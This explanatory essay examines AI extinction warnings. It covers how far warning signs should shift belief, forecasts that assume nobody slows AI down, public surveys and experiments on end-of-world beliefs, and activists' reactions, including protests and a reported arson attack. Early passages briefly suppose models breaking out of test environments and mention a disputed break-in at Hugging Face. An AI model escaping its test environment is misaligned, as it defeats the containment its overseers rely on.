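Suppose a reader gives a 1 in 200 chance that a warning about losing control of AI is right. The reader decides in advance to watch for one sign, that models break out of their test environments. Suppose it would appear 90% of the time if the warning were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong. (These rates are invented.) If the sign appears, the odds become

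1/199 × 0.90/0.05 = 18/199

which is a probability of about 8%. A second sign that was equally good and independent of the first would raise it to about 62%.

| Starting probability | After one sign with 5% false positives | After two such signs | After one sign with 60% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (failed prophecies) | 8% | 62% | 0.7% |
| 24% (tornado warnings) | 85% | 99% | 32% |

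The quality of the warning sign matters as well as the choice of comparison class. The dispute over the break-in at Hugging Face is largely about the false positive rate, which is how often such break-ins would happen even if AI never posed a threat to humanity. If Dinaburg is right that they are familiar security failures, that rate is high and the last column is closer to the truth. Two break-ins by similar models in similar tests would also count for little more than one, because they are not independent.

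### Whether AI warners have already cried wolf

Another criticism is that people who warn of AI extinction have already been wrong. At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount such predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". This counts against those who gave the warnings only if they had predicted that those particular systems would end the world.

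Jones writes that technology leaders have called unimaginable risks imminent for years and that "none of that has come to pass". As evidence of the warnings, he links to a news report on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which gave no date. Most of the other failures he lists are promises rather than false alarms. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Elon Musk said about fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These failures show that technology executives can be poor forecasters.

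No prominent AI researcher or campaigner appears to have predicted that AI would cause human extinction by a date that has now passed. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast comes closest. In late 2024 the writer who had looked into trains and electricity asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none. That was a weak test, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the writer's views. But the critics the writer quoted had not cited any examples either. Hinton's 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years can't be proved wrong before 2043, and Coxon's warning runs to the end of the decade.

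The charge of raising false alarms is stronger for warnings about particular models. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse such as disinformation. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The warning was a false alarm, or at least excessively cautious, but nobody at OpenAI had said that GPT-2 would cause human extinction.

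A more serious example is a 2023 report in which The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations. It thought these models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released one such model, Llama 2-70B, for anyone to download, and no catastrophe followed. The report did not predict a disaster, and a model can be capable of harm without causing any. Still, the threshold now looks much too low, and critics can reasonably cite it as evidence of poor judgement.

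A person can also raise many false alarms without making a mistake. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The boy who cried wolf*, work out when the boy in the fable should have called for help. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, an alarm costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, silence could cost $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10% (60/600), even though up to 90% of his alarms could then be false.

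The same reasoning could justify warnings about AI even if the probability of disaster is much lower, since the possible loss is far greater. But it can't show that the estimated probability is right. Extinction can happen only once, so people can't check the estimate over many trials, as the villagers could check the boy's over many nights. People who warn about AI therefore need to make predictions about smaller events that others can check.

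### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many recent forecasts are difficult to check because they are conditional. The AI Futures Project's latest dates and Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If somebody does, these forecasts will be neither right nor wrong.

If a forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down, scoring it only in cases without a slowdown can be misleading. People are more likely to slow AI down when progress looks dangerously fast, so the remaining cases may be mostly ones where progress was slow. Imagine 100 worlds, in 50 of which superintelligence would arrive this year if nobody intervened. A forecaster who gives it a 50% chance without a slowdown is exactly right. Now suppose governments intervene in 80% of the fast worlds and 20% of the slow ones, and always delay superintelligence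 beyond this year. That leaves 10 fast worlds and 40 slow ones without a slowdown. Superintelligence arrives in only 10 of those 50, or 20%, so the forecast looks much too high. If competition makes companies less willing to slow down when progress is fastest, the forecast will look too low instead.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by also giving the chance of a slowdown and the chance of the event if one happens. For example, someone might expect a slowdown with 40% probability, and put the chance of superintelligence at 10% with a slowdown and 50% without:

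0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 34%

The 34% forecast applies whatever governments and companies decide, so anyone can score it against what happens. Scoring the 10% and 50% forecasts also requires knowing whether a slowdown occurred, so the forecaster should define one in advance, for example as a 30% fall in the leading companies' training spending, lasting at least six months.

A 34% forecast is still hard to judge from one outcome. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction will be free to claim they were "90 percent right". This is a fair criticism of a warning that consists of a single number. Forecasters could make their warnings more testable by also stating which signs they expect by when, and how much they would lower their estimate if those signs didn't appear. For example, someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 could say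 they will halve their estimate if companies still need human researchers for most of their research at the end of 2027.

The writer who asked for failed predictions set such a limit in early 2025. The writer said that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say the AI safety community cried wolf. Few people who warn about AI have committed themselves so clearly. But the promise has no exception for a slowdown, so if governments banned superintelligence in 2028 and the ban held, the writer would have to count the warnings as a false alarm.

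## Surveys and experiments on belief in a near end

Nearly one in three participants in a recent survey of Americans thought the world would end within their lifetime. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, found that those who thought the end was near were more willing than others to support drastic action against global dangers.

### Who expects the end, and what else they believe

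Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. To find out what else people believed about it, Matthew Billet and three other psychologists developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. It covers five beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

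The main survey had 1,409 American participants, who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. After filling in the questionnaire, each participant read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). They rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending a huge part of the national budget or imposing martial law.

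| Belief about the end | What went with it |
|---|---|
| It is near | Seeing the risk as more severe; more support for extreme measures |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing the risk as more severe |
| A divine force will cause it | Less support for extreme measures |
| I have some control over it | More willingness to accept dramatic government intervention |
| It will be good | More tolerance of the risk, but also more support for extreme measures |

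The last row puzzled the researchers, who might have expected people looking forward to the end to do nothing about it. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet suggested that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they think they have a part to play and a utopia will follow. This explains their tolerance of the threats better than their support for martial law.

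All of these results are correlations, so they do not show that believing in a near end makes people want drastic action. The causation could be reversed, since someone frightened by climate change may conclude that the world is ending. The team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, which makes some other explanations less likely but does not rule out reverse causation. The questions also overlap, because believing that humans will soon destroy the world nearly implies believing that human-made risks are severe.

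Billet sometimes claims more than his data support. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, he says that dread of a climate apocalypse "undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change". In his survey, however, people who expected a near end caused by humans supported more action.

The share in the whole country may differ from one in three because the team recruited for religious variety, and nonreligious participants thought the end was further off than religious ones did. Billet told DW that people also mean different things by the end of the world. Some mean human extinction, some mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some imagine a comet or solar flare destroying the planet.

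Most AI extinction warnings describe an end that is fairly near, caused by humans and still preventable. In Billet's survey, each of those beliefs was associated with taking risks more seriously or accepting stronger measures. But only about 280 people answered questions about technological risks, a category that combined AI with disinformation. The survey also measured beliefs people already held, perhaps for decades, so a warning that the end is near may not have the same effect.

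### How soon the public expects AGI

How people react to a predicted date presumably depends on what they already expected. In a 2023 survey of Americans, the median guess was that AGI would arrive in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The researchers deliberately didn't define these terms, so some respondents may have been thinking of something close to the chatbots they had just started using.

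Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society*, described the technology instead of naming it and got very different results. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 completed the survey. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and they tended to expect this more than 20 years away. 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years.

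Swedes may be more sceptical than Americans, but the wording of the questions probably explains more of the gap. Every type of job includes nursing and roofing, which few people would think of when they hear "AGI".

More of the Swedish respondents (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines as good as humans at every job. Fewer should expect superintelligence, since it is supposed to be the greater achievement. Some respondents may have imagined a machine that is brilliant and dangerous but can't do manual work such as mending a roof. Or, like many of the AI researchers in Grace's survey, they may have had no settled forecast.

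Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 47% of the sample, were optimists, and about one in nine of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In a second group, almost as large, about two-thirds expected it, but four out of five people in the group expected medical breakthroughs. The remaining 11% doubted that AI would change much at all. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were less likely to be in this sceptical group, but self-rated knowledge did not clearly distinguish the optimists from the worried group. Warnings about superintelligence therefore reach many people who already find them partly believable and who also want AI's possible benefits.

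Both surveys are old for this subject, and expectations may have changed since 2024.

### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes people more worried. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs, from software engineering to teaching and nursing. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, the control, read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

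Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for a basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those participants were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but their policy preferences were no different.

Press accounts differ on which date worried people most. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) first reports that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious, but later that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that 2060 caused more worry than 2026.

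That last claim does not follow from the fact that only the 2060 group differed significantly from the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two of them would have to be at least roughly 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If, to use invented numbers, the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 forecast by 0.10, only the first effect would be significant, although the 0.03 gap between them could easily be chance. The safest reading is the one in the paper's abstract, that a nearer date made no general difference.

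Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable. If so, a near date may make the danger matter more to people but also make them less inclined to believe it, and the two effects could cancel out. The experiment did not measure how credible people found the forecasts, so it cannot separate these effects. It could also have missed a small effect, since groups of 610 give only about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations, and less for smaller differences.

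The experiment concerned jobs, so its results may not apply to extinction. A 55-year-old worker who reads that AI will take jobs in 2060 can expect to have retired by then. The same date is less comforting if the prediction is that AI will kill everyone, because the worker's children can expect to be alive in 2060. People can also prepare for unemployment by saving or learning another trade, but an individual can do little to prepare for extinction.

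### Extinction against other warnings about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages that campaigners for stricter AI rules could use to warn the public. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

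Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, and children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among those aged 18 to 24. The abstract's claim that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is therefore too strong.

Trippenbach and colleagues measured which of 18 messages people preferred, so one theme would have scored lowest even if every message had made people eager to write to their representatives. Because the test had no group that saw no message, it doesn't show whether any of the messages would lead to action. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can also lower a theme's score a lot. A line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for the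 mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero.

The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, and they believe the extinction risk is real. They would presumably have been glad to find that people respond to it, which makes the result more credible. Their explanation is less secure. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover, but the message test measured none of these. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, yet they did better than extinction. The third reason could account for this, since people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, but then fear of death would explain little of the difference.

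Some critics have the opposite worry, that extinction warnings are too effective and distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that stylistic differences would not affect the results.

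The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence on present harms was mixed:

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
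| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, the usual threshold would produce three or four apparent discoveries, so it matters that they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 was clearly significant, and it is in the opposite direction from distraction. The drop of 0.42 is the best evidence for the critics, but it narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

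These results make it unlikely that reading about extinction stops people caring about bias or fake news. They are less relevant to critics' worries about research money, newspaper space and politicians' time, because those are limited, while a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious. Reading five headlines in an online survey is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

Participants considered existential harm less likely than present harms, but they rated its impact, if it happened, about the same. This is probably because the scale couldn't show how much worse extinction would be, or because people don't picture extinction very concretely, rather than because they think it would matter only as much as a wave of misinformation.

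The likelihood question covered the next ten years for all participants, so Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of a warning's subject, not its date.

### An evening at Harvard

Longer exposure may have a larger effect than a few headlines. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might absorb human values from human writing. Audience members estimated the risk before and after.

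Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after an hour's discussion. The survey asked how likely human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to impede them. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the survey offered only seven ranges as answers. The two medians are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%", so the median could jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

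Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as if people were equally likely to move up or down, so the upward movement was almost certainly not chance. But the figure doesn't explain why people moved, and there was no control group that, for example, heard a talk by a sceptic. People may also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker co-wrote the paper. The main analysis omits about half of the roughly 180 people present because researchers could not match two surveys for them.

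The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

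The bottom row reflects only two people who changed their minds, so it shows very little about experts. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to the newcomers', which suggests that the rest of the table doesn't show newcomers catching up with people the arguments had already persuaded. If an hour-long talk like this one permanently raised estimates by 12 points, the well-read people should have arrived with higher ones. The effect may wear off, or people who read more about the risk may also read more of the replies to the arguments. A second survey six months later would help settle this.

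The Harvard audience was unusual, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, though their question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

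Neither the risk question nor the book's central claim includes a date. The event is therefore some evidence that a warning can raise people's estimates of the risk without a claim that the end is near.

### Whether believers mean what they say

The studies so far all record what people say, and people can say that the world is about to end without risking anything. In May 2012, the polling company Ipsos found that one in seven people around the world thought the end was near, and that 8% named December of that year, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar finished. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (Uehiro Oxford Institute, 2024) expresses doubt that they meant it, since few seem to have visited their loved ones or taken out big loans they would never have to repay. This doubt is reasonable, although nobody appears to have checked how many people took out such loans.

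Harold Camping's prediction that the world would end on May 21, 2011 let economists test belief with money. Anyone sure of this should have regarded a cheque payable after that date as worthless. For *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) recruited participants at a table outside Camping's Bible study on two Sundays that May. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who expect Christ to return but do not claim to know when.

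Each participant saw amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every one they would rather have in four weeks than $5 immediately. The researchers then flipped coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew one of the amounts at random. A participant who had circled it got a cheque for that amount dated four weeks ahead, and anyone else got $5 immediately. Participants did best by answering honestly, because their answers determined which amounts they would accept but not which one was drawn.

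The median respondent among the 29 Adventists wanted $7 to wait instead of taking $5 at once. Of the 23 Camping followers, only one would wait for less than $500, and that person wanted $200. Nearly all the others preferred the immediate $5 to any later payment they were offered.

Augenblick and colleagues turned these choices into a probability. The Adventists' median suggests that people valued money four weeks away at 5/7, or about 71%, of its face value, simply because they had to wait. If the followers were equally impatient, then someone who was just willing to accept $500 must have given the end of the world a probability of

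1 − 5/(0.71 × 500) ≈ 98.6%

Those who refused $500 must have been even more certain. This is consistent with their survey answers, in which the vast majority said they were certain.

The economists also varied the cost of believing by giving the choice a 50% chance of counting for some participants and a 6% chance for others. Their theory was that people choose to believe partly because they think belief will save them, so a higher cost should have deterred those who were only just convinced. They found no significant difference, but with 23 people they could have detected only a very large one.

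About half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some thought the survey was too much like gambling or like work on the Sabbath. They were probably among the stricter believers, so their absence is unlikely to have exaggerated the result.

The low stakes are a more serious problem. Someone willing to wait for any amount above $5 would have received $79 on average if the choice counted. By insisting on $5, a follower gave up about $74, but the choice had only a 50% or 6% chance of counting, so the expected loss was about $37 or $5. A person with private doubts might pay that much to feel loyal. The jobs and savings that some followers gave up outside the experiment are harder to explain this way, and most of them seem to have sincerely believed a prediction that was wrong.

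Calling AI warnings mere marketing accuses the people who make them of insincerity, but the same test would be a poor way to check that accusation for most of them. A person who gives a 10% chance of extinction before the later payment should ask for about $5.56 instead of $5, plus whatever they want for waiting. The Adventists wanted $7 for waiting four weeks, although they had no particular fear of May 21. Ordinary differences in patience would therefore hide a 10% belief, and the test would identify only people who were nearly certain. For the same reason, saving for retirement while warning of a 10% risk does not show that the warning is false or insincere.

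### What a false alarm does to the next warning

Experiments on false alarms come from outside AI, and most use dangers that people can face repeatedly. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* appeared in 1984, threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, their bodies showed less fear. However, people can heed a warning without being afraid.

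In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect whether people follow advice. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computerised adviser recommended when to salt, and its false alarm rate varied between groups. Very high rates led to worse decisions, as the fable of the boy who cried wolf would suggest, but so did very low ones. Slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions.

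In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. They estimated that tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. This was not an experiment, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the economists could not fully control for. But the result suggests that the effect of false alarms is large enough to matter outside a laboratory.

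LeClerc and Joslyn's result about probabilities is the most relevant to AI. A mild morning proves an adviser wrong if they said "it will freeze tonight", but not if they said there was a 30% chance. On this evidence, warnings such as Christiano's, which give a probability over a stated period, should lose less trust when nothing happens than a flat prediction would. This advantage may disappear if newspapers leave out the percentage.

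The comparison has limits. The people salting roads found out each morning whether the advice had been right, and over many nights they could learn how far to trust it. Someone who hears in 2026 that AI may kill everyone within a decade gets no such feedback for ten years, and in that time will hear dozens of other warnings from different people. A road-salting game can't show whether the public treats these warnings as repeated false alarms from one source or as predictions from many separate forecasters.

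### The missing experiment on extinction dates

Billet's survey and Menon and Zhang's experiment seem to conflict. People who think the end is near want more drastic action, but people who read that job losses are near do not ask for more help. A belief that someone has held for years, perhaps as part of a religion, may shape their politics in a way that a paragraph in a survey cannot. Or nearness may have no effect of its own, and some people may simply be more alarmed about everything. An experiment could help decide between these explanations, but the one that varied the date was about jobs, and the ones about extinction did not vary it.

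The studies agree more that reading or hearing about a danger from AI, whether unemployment or extinction, makes people rate that danger somewhat higher. Changing their policy preferences is harder. Menon and Zhang found no change at all, and the Harvard audience had little room to move because nearly everyone already agreed. That audience's agreement is compatible with the message test, in which extinction came last, because the test used a broad sample of Americans and made them choose between extinction and their jobs.

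None of these researchers compared a group told that AI could cause extinction within a year or two with a group told that it could do so by the end of the century. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years, but such questions measure what people already expect and can't show how a warning with a particular date would affect them.

Researchers could use existing forecasts. Christiano's covers a year, Hubinger's a decade and Ord's the period to 2100, and all three put the risk at roughly 10% or more. An experimenter would have to use the same event and the same source in all three versions. Otherwise, people might be reacting to the difference between takeover and death, or to who made the forecast, rather than to the time period.

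Researchers must also decide what else to hold constant. A 10% risk in one year is much more dangerous than a 10% risk spread over 74 years, or about 0.14% a year. If the one-year risk frightened people more, they might be responding sensibly to the higher yearly risk. To isolate the effect of nearness, some groups would have to read about a 10% chance of extinction in a single year, such as 2028, 2040 or 2080, and virtually none in other years. That is less realistic, but only the timing of the danger changes.

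The experiment would also need to ask how believable people found the warning, to test Menon and Zhang's suggestion that near dates put people off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, each group would need about 1,570 people. Three dates and a control group would therefore need about 6,300 participants, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments. If one of the dates were two years away, the researchers could return to the same people after it had passed, give them a new warning and see whether they still listened.

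## How people who accept short timelines act

Some people who expect superintelligence within a few years have stopped saving for retirement, left university, gone on hunger strike or postponed the training of a major AI model. Most of the evidence comes from reporters' interviews, court papers and activist groups' own statements. Reporters look for striking behaviour, so their cases don't show how common it is.

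### Savings, careers and shelters

Nate Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. He left Google in 2014 to join MIRI and still has the account he opened there, Gioino reports. Someone who had saved $10,000 a year over that decade and earned 5% a year above inflation would now have about $126,000.

Rob Price, a reporter at Business Insider, collected similar cases, which the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) translated in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*. Daniel Kokotajlo told Price that he has less money each year than the year before. A safety researcher whom Price calls Henry thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He has given up dating to concentrate on his work and gives a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He also planned a shelter against engineered diseases, a tent with filtered air pumped in so that germs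 can't enter through the gaps. He expected it to cost less than $10,000, including three years of food. The entrepreneur Ulrik Horn sells ready-made shelters for $39,000.

Some people with short timelines stop saving for retirement because they expect to be dead. Others stop because they expect AI to change the world so much that a pension will be pointless. The decision to stop saving therefore doesn't show which future a person expects. The Chinese blogger also repeats a story that young AI researchers have taken up smoking because they think AI will cure cancer before they get it. If the story is true, those researchers have short timelines but don't expect extinction.

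Some students have changed their plans too. Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, took permanent leave and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. She told Forbes in 2025 that she had worried AI might kill her before she could graduate. A few such departures from famous universities made the news, but they don't show whether students in general are leaving because of AI. Blair also left for a job in the field she cared about, as students have long done.

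Fear of nuclear war has also led people to give up pensions. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, about working at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In their late twenties, Ellsberg and his colleague Alain Enthoven declined RAND's very generous retirement plan because neither thought he would live to collect it. They had read secret estimates that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, and Ellsberg lived until 2023, when he was 92.

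Ellsberg was plainly sincere, and the Cuban missile crisis soon showed that nuclear war was a real possibility, but his secret information was wrong. Employees of AI companies who cite what they have seen inside may be right. Their willingness to make sacrifices is good evidence that they believe what they say, but it doesn't show that they are right, since Ellsberg made a sacrifice too.

A columnist asked whether a worried person should pay into a pension in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The headline combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's nearer date. Even at those odds, saving makes sense for most people. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows 4.3-fold in 30 years. A 10% chance of never collecting it lowers the expected sum to 3.9 times the contribution. A 50% chance lowers it to 2.2 times, which is like earning 2.6% a year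 above inflation without that risk. At Soares's odds, spending the money now starts to look reasonable, especially for someone who thinks it could help prevent the disaster.

These figures leave out how useful the money would be to a survivor. If AI makes everyone rich, a pension will hardly matter, but if it makes human work worthless, savings may be all a person has. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) put the question to a forum where many people have short timelines. The first two people to reply advised against stopping. One wrote that somebody who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. Two replies are too few to show what most people there do, but they show that accepting short timelines doesn't commit anyone to Soares's choice.

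### Hunger strikes and blockades

On September 1, 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. "Let us act as if this emergency is real," he wrote on X (quoted in The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Both men wanted the companies to stop racing towards AGI, but neither company did.

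Reichstadter had co-founded Stop AI in 2024 with Sam Kirchner, after both were involved in PauseAI, a larger group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law, which PauseAI forbids. The two groups share much the same fear, so that fear alone doesn't explain their different tactics.

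In February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but the protesters refused. A jury later convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, of trespassing and interfering with a business, among other charges, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

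Kirchner's case is the best-documented example of distress. Friends said he seemed to be suffering because he believed that smarter-than-human AI was imminent and would almost certainly kill everyone, and that he often talked about AI killing his sister. In November 2025 he argued with other members of Stop AI over the wording of a protest message. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, wanted a more hopeful tone. Hall says Kirchner then demanded access to the group's money, punched him in the head when Hall refused, and told him the next day that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner and warned the police and several AI companies that he might be dangerous. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed. Kirchner had disappeared and was still missing in July 2026.

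Kirchner's friends, who knew him well, blamed the strain partly on his belief that little time was left. They also described him as hot-headed and dogmatic, and he had just lost an argument within a group he had founded. No one can tell from one person's crisis how much each of these contributed.

A different reaction would be fatalism, the belief that nothing people do will matter. Soares seemed close to it in August 2025, when he said "We've run out of time" to develop sufficient technical safeguards. But losing hope in a technical solution made a political one seem more urgent. He moved from research to raising the alarm, and in September he and Yudkowsky published their book. He told an interviewer in 2026 that he did not think the catastrophe was inevitable. Referring to an essay by C. S. Lewis about living with the atomic bomb, he said that if the end came, it should find people lobbying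 their governments for treaties.

Others have tried to reach more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups have been approaching popular video makers, some because they want the public to know that time to act may be running out. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has worked on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

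Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". Prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, among other crimes, and he pleaded not guilty.

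In December 2025, Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's public server: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to KRDO, he had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase alludes to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer in 2024.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home and said the attacker had never been a member. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. On Stop AI's forum, he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when told it would. The head of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called the attack "utterly indefensible"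 in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

Goldman also reports a dispute over whether extinction warnings were partly to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI fears, argued that young, anxious people can become radicalised when prominent figures keep insisting the end is near, even if nobody tells them to be violent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that people can easily confuse groups seeking regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns could increase resentment.

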